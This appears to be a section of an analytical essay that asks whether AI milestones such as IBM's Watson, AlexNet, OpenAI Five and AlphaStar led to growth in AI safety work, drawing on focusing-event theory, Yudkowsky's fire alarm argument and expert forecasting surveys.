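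Harm matters because it starts an argument about who or what failed. Campaigners can then say that their preferred policy would have prevented the damage. They have to act before interest fades, so they usually rely on proposals they already have. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, Congress passed the Patriot Act well before the official commission had reported. Conservative politicians had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that groups often try to widen or contain the debate after such an event.

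Two accidents show how much visible harm matters. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, television showed oil-covered birds and sea mammals in a famous wilderness. Environmental groups testified in Congress more often than before and named the spill, while oil companies appeared less often and spoke of spills in general terms. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. The nuclear industry was much more willing to discuss it than oil companies were to discuss the *Exxon Valdez*, and presented it as proof that the safety systems had worked.

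Watson met some of the conditions but missed the important ones:

| Condition | Watson in February 2011 |
|---|---|
| Rare | Yes |
| Sudden and outside the main actors' control | No, IBM and the producers planned and advertised it |
| Harm, or a sign of future harm | No harm; some writers warned of future job losses |
| A particular community affected | No, apart from two good-humoured losing contestants |
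| Public and policymakers learn of it together | Yes |
| An organised group ready to use it | Yes, but the group was IBM |
| A proposal ready to attach to it | IBM had products to sell; safety advocates had no specific response to offer |

The Jeopardy! episodes included short films explaining Watson, which Broadcasting & Cable called a first for the show. Adweek described the first two nights as "half competition, half infomercial". IBM said the same technology would soon transform other industries. Nobody with a comparable audience told viewers that Watson was an early sign of danger.

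Watson fits Kingdon's idea of a symbol better than Birkland's idea of an event. Kingdon's example was the CAT scanner, which became a symbol of rising medical costs because people were already uneasy about them. Such symbols reinforce existing concerns and rarely start new ones. In early 2011, with American unemployment around 9%, a machine that could answer questions fitted existing worries about work. There was no widespread worry about losing control of AI for Watson to reinforce.

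The theory is about what governments discuss, and donors to a small charity may behave differently. Birkland's *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, so it cannot show that a harmless event never has an effect. Some other researchers count major scientific breakthroughs among the events that can change policy. The reasoning could also be circular, since it is easy to decide afterwards that an event with no effect must have lacked something. Explaining Watson's lack of effect by its lack of harm at least avoids that problem, because anyone could have seen at the time that it did no harm.

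### Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument

In 2017, Yudkowsky gave a more general reason why even a famous milestone might produce no response. He argued there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. His argument starts from a well-known psychology experiment.

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes they let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups, according to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico. In a third version, each participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and only one of ten participants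 reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and went on with the questionnaire for the full six minutes, according to a passage from the researchers' account that Alex (2008) reproduces in *The Smoke-Filled Room*.

The result for groups is more surprising than it first looks. If each of three students had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored the others, the chance that at least one would report it is:

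1 − 0.25³ = 98%

Nearly all eight groups should have raised the alarm. The usual explanation is that each student looked at the others to see whether to worry, found them calm, and did not realise that they were also checking how everyone else reacted.

These are small samples, and the finding does not hold for every emergency. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular claims, describes a later study of security-camera footage from three places. In public conflicts, the chance that at least one bystander would step in was about 90%, and it was highest when the most people were around. But a fight is easier to recognise than an emergency of unknown cause, such as the smoke, and AI milestones seem more like the smoke.

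Yudkowsky's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. **People hold back from reacting to an ambiguous danger because they might look foolish.** Doubt about the danger itself is a smaller part of the problem.
2. **A fire alarm removes the embarrassment.** Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for walking out.
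3. **No AI milestone can do the same.** People can always say that the task turned out to be easier than expected. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, much of what people learned was that a machine could play chess without general intelligence.
4. **Experts will not settle the matter in advance.** In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped to build the first aeroplane. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.
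5. **Anyone waiting for a clear signal will therefore wait until it is too late.** Yudkowsky had seen this with donors in his institute's early years. People who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to give next year when the time came.

Under this argument, attention differs from permission to act, because millions of people can know about an event while each still thinks a strong reaction would seem odd. The third premise fits the reception of Watson especially well, because The New Atlantis explained the win by pointing out how much the clues suited a search engine. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists other supposed signs of imminent AGI, such as winning at chess or passing for human in conversation, that machines later achieved without general alarm. It adds that some people saw ChatGPT as a partial exception.

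### Objections to the argument

Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote the most detailed reply, *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She argues that real fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky says, because people often ignore them. In one experiment, participants kept filling in questionnaires while an alarm rang, often because they assumed someone would lead them out if it mattered. If an alarm doesn't reliably make people act, the lack of one for AI explains less of the inaction on AI risk than it seems to. Grace accepts that people are less cautious when others are watching, but thinks fear of embarrassment is only part of the reason.

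One could answer Grace that her evidence doesn't refute Yudkowsky's practical point. If most dangers come without a signal that makes action acceptable, then society is badly prepared for many of them, including AI. This seems right, but it means that AI is not special in this respect, and it makes the comparison with other risks more important. People sometimes prepare for dangers long before any alarm, and the fire alarm argument alone does not explain why they would fail to do so for AI.

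Other readers of Yudkowsky pointed out that people learn to respond to fire alarms through drills at school. Even a weak or arbitrary signal can work if everyone has agreed beforehand what to do when it comes. On this view, a donor could have decided in 2010 to give a certain sum if a computer won *Jeopardy!*, and the match would have served as that donor's alarm. But fire drills exist because fires are common and familiar, and nobody has ever seen an AGI.

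The most important objection in Watson's case is that an event can alarm a few people even if the rest of society ignores it. AI safety work had only a few supporters in 2011, and many of them no longer cared whether outsiders found their views strange. Thiel could have doubled his gift without public approval. General embarrassment may explain why few newcomers arrived, but it does not explain why existing supporters gave no more than usual. A likelier reason is that they already expected results like this one.

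### Why attention was not enough

The reactions to Watson also show little sign of embarrassment. In the smoke experiment, people hide a private worry. Ford discussed mass unemployment openly in a business magazine, and Aaronson readily gave a date for the singularity when a reader asked, so neither seems to have been hiding a fear of AI. They concluded from Watson's performance that dangerous AI was still very far away, or might never come. Giving people permission to act would have made little difference to anyone who held that view.

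New safety work therefore seems not to have followed because most people who noticed Watson's win had no reason to act on it. This one case is enough to reject the claim that public attention always brings visible growth in safety work, although a few thousand dollars from impressed viewers could easily go unnoticed in the accounts. Watson's win is no test of the narrower claim that public attention to the dangers of AI would be enough, because almost everyone who discussed the match was talking about television, jobs or how clever the machine really was.

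## AlexNet in 2012 and the role of expert recognition

AlexNet's reception was almost the opposite of Watson's. Hardly anyone outside computer science heard of it in 2012, but within a year or two specialists in image recognition had switched to its methods. If expert recognition were enough to bring money and people into AI safety work, some growth should have followed by the end of 2014. MIRI's accounts show no growth beyond the usual fluctuations.

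### What AlexNet was

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs that online workers sorted into about 22,000 categories. Its annual contest used 1,000 of those categories, with about 1.2 million photographs for training and 150,000 for testing. Each entry could offer five labels for a test photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five was right.

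Two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the 2012 contest with their professor, Geoffrey Hinton. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reprint their original paper with a new prologue and epilogue. Their network had eight layers and processed a photograph in three stages:

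1. The first layer compared small patches of the picture, 11 pixels square, with 96 patterns called filters. Each filter moved across the whole picture and gave a high number wherever it found a match. This sliding comparison is called convolution.
2. Four more convolutional layers did the same to the output of the layer before, so they could respond to combinations of simpler patterns.
3. Three final layers combined all of these signals and gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

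The filters came from training, not human design, and many in the first layer ended up responding to edges at a particular angle or to blobs of colour.

Using the same filters everywhere in the picture saves a lot of computation. The first layer's filters contain 11 × 11 × 3 × 96 = 34,848 adjustable numbers (the 3 is for red, green and blue). If each of the layer's 290,400 outputs had its own link to each of the picture's 150,528 numbers, that layer alone would need about 44 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 60 million in all of AlexNet.

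AlexNet's 60 million parameters were a lot to train in 2012. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips built for video games that do many simple calculations at once. Each artificial neuron used a simpler rule than was usual, passing on positive signals unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. In a test on a smaller network, this rule made learning about six times faster than an older one. To stop the network from memorising its training photographs, the team randomly switched off half the neurons in two of the layers at each step.

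On 150,000 photographs, AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the larger ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest's photographs had an error of 18.2%, still eight points lower than the runner-up's.

The runner-up used hand-designed image features, which most vision researchers then thought necessary. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference had rejected a neural network paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it gave no insight into how to design a vision system. AlexNet was strong evidence that a general learning method could beat hand-designed features if it had enough data and computing power. The team also expected that faster chips and bigger datasets alone would improve its results.

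The next three contests bore this out. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) lists the best error for each year, from which the size of each improvement follows:

| Year | Best top-5 error | Cut from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.77% | |
| 2012 | 15.31% | 41% |
| 2013 | 11.20% | 27% |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 41% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 46% |

The error rate fell by at least as large a proportion in both 2014 and 2015 as it had with AlexNet in 2012. Someone who saw only the 2012 result could reasonably have taken it for a one-time jump. It wasn't clear until about 2014 that errors were still falling just as fast.

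### Who noticed, and how quickly

Vision researchers switched to deep neural networks "over the next year or two", according to Krizhevsky and colleagues. This is the winners' own account, but others agree that the result was important. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits AlexNet with starting a boom that has lasted ever since.

Companies moved even faster. In March 2013, about half a year after the contest, the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) announced that Google had bought the small company Hinton and his two students had set up the year before. Vision Systems Design's *Google buys into neural nets* reported that Krizhevsky and Sutskever would both move to Google, and mentioned their advance in object recognition. Google, Facebook, Apple, Baidu and Microsoft were soon competing for the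 leading researchers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*. By then LeCun, whose paper the vision conference had rejected, was running Facebook's AI laboratory.

AlexNet was one of several results that drew this interest from many specialists. In 2011 Microsoft researchers, building on work with the Toronto group, had used a deep network to cut the error rate on a standard speech recognition test from 24% to about 16%. The rate had stayed at about 24% for more than a decade, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

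Expert recognition brought in money and people well within the response window, but they went into building more capable systems. For a vision researcher impressed by AlexNet, the obvious next step was to train a better network. The same researcher could not have learned from the result that such networks might one day be dangerous, or that anyone was paying people to study the problem.

### What newspaper readers learned

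On 23 November 2012 the *New York Times* published *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012), which also ran on the front page of its print edition. Markoff described several recent successes but left out the ImageNet contest. His example from Hinton's group was a competition run by the drug company Merck, in which students used deep learning to find molecules that might make good medicines. He also described a Swiss program that identified 99.46% of a set of German traffic signs, slightly better than the best of 32 people, and a Microsoft lecture in China at which software turned the speaker's English into spoken Mandarin.

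Markoff mentioned two dangers: cheaper surveillance and robots that replace workers. Hinton's remark near the end was probably the most relevant to anyone worried about losing control of AI. He told Markoff that the approach scaled beautifully, and that researchers basically just needed to "keep making it bigger and faster". Markoff presented this as good news about a promising technology.

Coverage of the Google purchase was also unlikely to make AlexNet famous. *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) described the company's speciality as getting machines to understand what people are trying to say. Even someone who followed technology news could easily have missed that the company's founders had just transformed image recognition.

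### What the safety field was doing

According to Timelines Wiki, MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced in April 2013 that the institute would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI". Its research agenda a year later still gave deep learning little emphasis. The other half of the field, the Future of Humanity Institute, worked mainly on broad questions about humanity's long-term future, which AI Impacts calls macrostrategy, and did only limited technical research. A deep learning specialist who became worried in 2013 would probably have struggled to find a safety job that used the same skills.

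MIRI's choice makes more sense given the kind of problem it studied. Before a program rewrites its own code, it should have good grounds to conclude that the new version will pursue the same goals. MIRI's researchers wanted to know what such reasoning could look like even in an idealised agent, described by logic and probability theory rather than as a particular piece of software. An answer would apply whether the agent recognised images with a neural network or with hand-written rules.

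AlexNet had very little to offer mathematicians trying to prove results about self-modifying agents. It took in a photograph and output 1,000 probabilities. It didn't choose actions, have plans or represent itself.

The wider case for worrying about AI didn't depend on recent results either. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price made that case in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, published in the *New York Times* in January 2013 (Price, 2013). To answer the objection that AI had a poor record so far, he argued that the human brain shows intelligence is physically possible, so people who understood how it works could in principle build something similar. He also challenged sceptics to name the step in evolution, from fish to mammals to humans, that no machine could ever take. He didn't point to the deep learning results that had been on the same newspaper's front page two months earlier.

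That argument is equally good before and after AlexNet. Much the same is true of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which later helped the field grow. When a critic attacked the book in 2016, the researchers Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe replied that it focused on why very capable AI could be disastrous, not on predicting that such AI would arrive soon.

The early AI safety field can fairly be criticised for giving too little weight to AlexNet as evidence about how powerful AI might be built. If systems learn their behaviour from data, their designers may not understand them well enough to prove anything about them, and a safety programme based on proof might be of little use. In hindsight, this was AlexNet's most important implication for safety research. It was much less clear in 2013, because a program that still failed on 15% of photographs when allowed five guesses was weak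 evidence that the same method would lead to general intelligence.

Safety researchers may still have noticed AlexNet, since a plan can leave out a result that its authors know well. Timelines Wiki's detailed chronology has no entry for the contest, but it also has none for AlphaGo's win in 2016, so the omission is not informative. At least one person with ties to the field was closely involved in deep learning. Shane Legg, who had once received a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch, co-founded DeepMind, which was training deep networks to play Atari games by 2013.

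### The Cambridge centre and a coincidence of dates

Two days after Markoff's article, newspapers reported that a proposed Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge would examine how technologies such as AI could threaten "our own existence" (Hui, 2012, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*). Judged by dates alone, a new safety organisation seems to have appeared within weeks of AlexNet.

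The founders' account rules that out. Price traces the centre to a taxi ride he shared with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price was about to take up a professorship at Cambridge, where he already knew the astronomer Martin Rees, who had warned about dangerous technologies for years. He introduced Rees to Tallinn, and the three set out to create the centre.

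Dated records support this account:

- **April 2012:** LessWrong carried a notice of the centre under the title *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University*, "x-risk" being short for existential risk. A forum post that November gives the date.
- **June 2012:** The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) reported that Rees, Price and Tallinn had formed a group of that name.
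- **Autumn 2012:** AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.
- **November 2012:** The founders sought press coverage, and newspapers around the world ran the story.
- **July 2013:** The centre launched, according to Timelines Wiki.

The burst of publicity in November was also planned. A project manager from the Future of Humanity Institute called it a deliberate "media splash" in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), the forum post that dates the April notice. He added that the centre had no employees yet and was still raising its initial funding. Another commenter checked 16 of the news stories and found that eight carried a picture from the *Terminator* films.

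In its announcement, the University of Cambridge mentioned image recognition only in passing, listing face recognition alongside financial trading as an example of rapidly developing AI for specific tasks. AlexNet cannot have caused the project, which was under way months before the contest. It could have made later donors more receptive to the centre, though nothing in the founders' account suggests that it did.

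### Did people ignore AlexNet, or did it act slowly?

The lack of growth in safety work by 2014 has two possible explanations. The people who funded and did safety work may have ignored AlexNet, and the later growth would have come without it. Or AlexNet may have had a slow effect, by encouraging companies to invest in deep learning, which led to more capable systems that eventually worried people with money or relevant skills.

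Some facts support the slow reading. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and set up an AI ethics board at the same time. Sutskever had moved to OpenAI by 2017. In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on practical safety problems in machine learning, and several of them later did safety work at OpenAI. These jobs probably would not have existed in the same form if deep learning had remained a minor academic interest.

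But a causal chain this long would also give AlexNet part of the credit for every reaction to AlphaGo and GPT-3, since both used deep learning. The boom might also have happened without AlexNet, just later. Deep networks had already improved speech recognition and won the traffic sign contest in 2011, and another team would probably have won ImageNet with one within a few years.

The growth in AI safety work in 2015 only partly fits the view that AlexNet had a delayed effect. Much of that growth was at MIRI, whose mathematical research did not draw on image recognition. MIRI's donors could still have given more because progress in deep learning alarmed them, so their reasons for giving matter more here than how MIRI used the money.

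Better evidence could separate the two readings:

| Evidence | If people ignored AlexNet | If AlexNet acted slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and emails by safety researchers, 2012–2014 | Little discussion, or no change in their forecasts | Forecasts revised, even if nobody acted yet |
| Donors' and founders' reasons for acting in 2014–2016 | A book, a friend or an older philosophical argument | Progress in deep learning |
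| Careers of people who joined from 2015 | A long-standing interest in AI risk | A move into deep learning after 2012, then into safety |
| Subjects of the new research | Theory that applies to any AI | Problems specific to systems that learn |

The last row is the easiest to check, and by 2016 its evidence is mixed. MIRI's theorists were still the largest group, while the newest posts were at AI companies. The slow reading is therefore most plausible for the safety teams inside AI companies, which needed both the investment and the researchers that deep learning had attracted. Even there, the growth cannot be attributed to AlexNet in particular unless a founder or funder says that the 2012 result, rather than the years of progress after it, changed their mind.

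## OpenAI Five and AlphaStar in 2018 and 2019 and the role of novelty

A plausible reason OpenAI Five and AlphaStar drew no visible response is that their results were not new enough. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol in 2016, so people may have expected machines to go on winning games and learned little when they did. Lack of attention is a poor explanation, because AI researchers and many people who play the two games followed both systems. When OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days in April 2019, 39,356 people took part.

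### Why the games are harder than Go

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. In *StarCraft II*, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's base. Both games are played in real time. The figures below come from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues).

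| | Go | *Dota 2* | *StarCraft II* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a game | About 150 moves | About 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions | About 10 minutes, with thousands of actions |
| Options at each decision | About 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 | About 10²⁶ |
| What a player can see | The whole board | The area near the team's own units | The area near the player's own units |

Because much of the map is hidden, a player has to guess what the enemy is doing and remember what was seen earlier. Long games make it hard to work out which of several thousand decisions led to a win. With so many options, a program that tries things at random will almost never find a useful plan. Many of the 10²⁶ options are nearly identical, such as sending a soldier to either of two neighbouring points, so the figure exaggerates the practical difference from Go.

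### How OpenAI Five learned and how it did

OpenAI Five learned by playing against its current version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes on a team. A win earned five points, but it came too late to guide most decisions, so OpenAI also rewarded things that good players value, such as collecting gold and damaging enemy buildings.

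A number called the discount factor, γ, determined how much the system cared about later rewards. A reward one decision away counts for γ times as much as an immediate one, a reward two decisions away for γ², and so on. With *T* seconds between decisions, the system looks ahead roughly this far:

*H* = *T* / (1 − γ)

OpenAI Five made a decision every 0.133 seconds. A horizon of 180 seconds required a discount factor (γ) of about 0.9993, so a reward three minutes away counted for about 37% as much as an immediate one. When the team lengthened a trained agent's horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes, the agent won more often. Ordinary trial-and-error learning could therefore handle fairly long plans.

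OpenAI Five used existing learning methods, and Berner and colleagues attribute its result mainly to scale. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months. They estimate that this was 25 times as long as AlphaGo's training and that the network was 20 times larger.

| Date | Opponent | Setting | Won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | A team of game commentators | Before an audience | 2–1 |
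| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Private | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | The International, the game's world championship | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Private | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Private | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Private | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | Public | 2–0 |

After its defeats in August 2018, OpenAI Five won all twelve of its listed games against professionals, but the first ten were private. The public only saw it lose at the world championship and then beat the champions eight months later.

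In the public games that followed, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, which OpenAI counted as wins. Without them, its win rate would still be about 99%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, some more than once.

### How AlphaStar learned and how it did

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to predict what human players would do next, using a public collection of recorded matches. With this imitation training alone, it ranked above 84% of human players on the game's official ladder.

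DeepMind then improved the agents with reinforcement learning, but simple self-play has a weakness in *StarCraft II*. Strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent may keep changing its approach without getting better. DeepMind's solution was a league in which different agents had different jobs:

- Main agents tried to beat everyone, and most often played the opponents that gave them the most trouble. An opponent that beat a main agent 60% of the time would come up three times as often as one that beat it 20% of the time.
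- Main exploiters played only the current main agents and looked for weaknesses in them.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 versions. Human data remained essential. In a smaller experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, an agent trained without it finished with a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's very easy built-in opponent. The full method reached 1,540.

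*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) gives a timeline of the first matches. On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar beat the professional player TLO by five games to none, though TLO was playing Protoss, which was not his usual choice among the game's three races. A week later AlphaStar beat MaNa, a higher-ranked player and a Protoss specialist, by the same score. DeepMind kept both results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. During the broadcast MaNa played a newer version and won, after finding a way to make it manage its army badly.

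Later that year AlphaStar played anonymously on the European ladder. Its final version reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, it finished in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players. That is about the top 135. Unlike AlphaGo and OpenAI Five, AlphaStar had not beaten the best players in the world.

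### Were the contests fair?

Critics mainly complained that OpenAI Five played a reduced version of *Dota 2*. It could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and its developers removed a few items that let one player control several units. If each team picks five different heroes, 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million match-ups, while the full 117 allow about 22 quadrillion. Human teams spend years learning how heroes combine, and the restriction made much of that knowledge useless.

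OpenAI Five also received the state of the game as numbers and saw all the available information at once, whereas a person has to look around the screen and click on things. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, a little faster than the typical human time of about 250 milliseconds in laboratory tests. Berner and colleagues do not think these differences badly distort the comparison with human players.

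Players complained mostly about AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind had limited how many actions it could take, and in its second game against MaNa it averaged 180 actions per minute to his 270. But Korzekwa went through the recordings and found that many of MaNa's actions did nothing. MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he switched back and forth between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar was fastest during the battle that probably decided the match.

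Over five-second periods, human professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute during combat. After discounting actions that only padded the count, Korzekwa found no human he could confidently place above about 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 on six occasions, with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won the matches because of its speed, but stressed that the comparison was much harder than critics assumed.

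In its first ten games AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, except for areas hidden from human players too, while people see about one screen at a time. The version that lost to MaNa in January had to move a camera as people do, but it also had half as much training as the versions that had beaten him, so we can't tell how much the camera mattered.

In a comment on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, one reader disagreed with the emphasis on speed, arguing that good players can move their hands fast enough to copy AlphaStar's moves but can't decide on them fast enough. If he is right, AlphaStar's speed was partly a form of skill. Fairness also matters less to someone worried about dangerous AI, since a dangerous system would not have to slow down to a human pace.

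DeepMind tightened the limits for the later ladder games. A member of the team told Rock Paper Shotgun, in *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, that the new version could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute. It also had to use the camera. In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind called the January version preliminary and described the new conditions as professionally approved.

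The dispute gave people a reason to discount the most dramatic results, AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa in December 2018. AlphaStar earned its October 2019 ranking under fairer conditions, but without a public win over a champion. OpenAI Five did beat the champions, but in a cut-down version of the game. There was never a single clear moment when a machine mastered a complex video game on human terms.

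### The argument from novelty

The claim that people did not respond because the victories were expected has four premises:

1. AlphaGo showed that deep learning could beat the best people at a game many had thought too hard for machines.
2. People therefore expected similar victories in other games, at roughly the time they came.
3. An expected result gives people little reason to change their minds about how near or dangerous powerful AI is.
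4. People who do not change their minds do not start giving money or change careers.

The third premise is close to a rule of probability, but it needs some care. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 20% chance that general AI will arrive within twenty years. She also thinks that if general AI is that near, a machine has a 90% chance of winning at *StarCraft II* by 2019, and that if it isn't, the chance is 70%. After the win, her estimate should be:

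(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 24%

She has learned only a little. If she had put the second chance at only 30%, her estimate would have risen to 43%. The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two chances. If she had put both at 5%, the win would have astonished her but left her estimate at 20%. A very surprising result can therefore provide no evidence about when general AI will arrive.

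The fourth premise is too strong. Some people may already believe that AI is dangerous but act only when a new result reminds them or a friend asks what they intend to do about it. Even an expected victory could prompt them to act.

### What forecasters had expected

The best evidence on the second premise comes from a survey of machine learning researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey asked them in May and June 2016, only two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when AI would first be able to do various things. The 24 who answered the *StarCraft II* question gave a median of six years, or 2022. Korzekwa, using AI Impacts' fuller results, gives the date as 2021.

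AlphaStar's first professional wins came two or three years before either date. AlphaGo had apparently led experts to expect a victory eventually, but not by the end of 2018. Even DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals sounded cautious when he was asked at a gaming convention in November 2018 whether people could play against the system that day. He said it was still a bit early in the research. AlphaStar beat TLO less than six weeks later.

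But the question required the system to play from a video of the screen, and AlphaStar received a list of units. On that reading, the forecast had not yet come true. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up to the survey, counts only two of the 2016 milestones, in poker and Atari games, as achieved by January 2022.

The difference also affects attempts to grade the forecasters. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a writer at the research group Rethink Priorities later changed the verdicts on *StarCraft II* and one other milestone, which worsened the experts' Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

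People closer to AI safety seem to have been less surprised. In early 2019 Korzekwa surveyed his friends, his colleagues at AI Impacts and members of an effective altruism group, and got 20 usable answers. Eight people had expected AlphaStar's level of play about when it happened, seven had expected it later and one had expected it sooner. The other four had no expectation. On average, the result came only about nine months earlier than expected.

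Some of them had probably revised their forecasts after November 2016, when DeepMind announced that it was working on the game. Others may have misremembered, since Korzekwa asked them after the event. In a later online discussion, one commenter recalled that such a win had seemed impossible before the matches. Another, who knew the game, replied that it was unsurprising after AlphaGo. The second premise therefore fits people following DeepMind's work much better than it fits AI researchers in general.

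### Did the surprise change anyone's mind?

A second survey, probably conducted in September and October 2019, after AlphaStar's January broadcast and OpenAI Five's win over OG, found no statistically significant change in researchers' forecasts for general AI. If novelty were the whole explanation, the researchers who had expected to wait until 2022 should have moved their forecasts earlier. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, compared with 2058 in the earlier survey. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, the date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for much confidence in that change.

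The 2016 and 2019 forecasts aren't exactly comparable. In 2016 researchers predicted when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2019 most researchers predicted when machines would do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker. The forecast did not move earlier, even though the second standard is easier to meet and that alone should have moved it.

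The same researchers did move their dates earlier for 13 of 18 specific milestones, including by 29 years for matching the best students in a famous mathematics competition. Yet *Forecasting AI Progress* found no significant correlation between a person's dates for these milestones and their date for human-level AI. Researchers could accept that machines would soon do many impressive things without concluding that human-level AI was any closer.

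An Atari result from 2020 is even harder to reconcile with the novelty explanation. In 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would beat people across a standard set of Atari games by late 2033. DeepMind's Agent57 did it in March 2020, more than thirteen years early. By this measure it was a much bigger surprise than AlphaStar, but people don't usually credit it with bringing money and staff into AI safety.

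Korzekwa saw two ways to interpret AlphaStar. Either AI could now plan ahead, balance priorities and invent tactics, or winning at *StarCraft II* required less of those abilities than people had thought. Yudkowsky had described the second reaction in his fire alarm argument, and people can react this way whether or not they expected the win. Experts who had thought AI would need until 2022 to win could decide afterwards that the game had been easier than it looked.

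Because OpenAI Five used no new methods, one person might conclude that OpenAI had merely spent more on computing and learned nothing fundamental, while another might be alarmed that existing methods needed only more computing to master such a complicated game. The second view has held up better, but holding it in 2019 required believing that the same approach would work on problems with no score and no perfect simulator.

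Some of the people best placed to be alarmed worked with the developers. Berner and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, for technical discussions. He could follow the system's progress through its ten private wins, so he was unlikely to learn much from the match against OG. The argument from novelty is probably right for people in his position.

### GPT-2 and the Georgetown grant

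Any change in safety work is hard to link to the games, because OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, three weeks after the AlphaStar broadcast. GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. OpenAI released only a smaller version at first, saying that people might misuse the full one, for example to write fake news. The decision started an argument among AI researchers about what was safe to publish.

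Someone who took up AI safety in the spring of 2019 could have been reacting to GPT-2, AlphaStar or both. GPT-2 may also have drawn attention away from the game victories, because its developer had attached a warning to it and neither victory came with one.

The other event was the $55 million grant for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The news was public by early March, when i360Gov reported it in *Georgetown announces AI focused center*. On dates alone, the grant looks like a very large response to AlphaStar.

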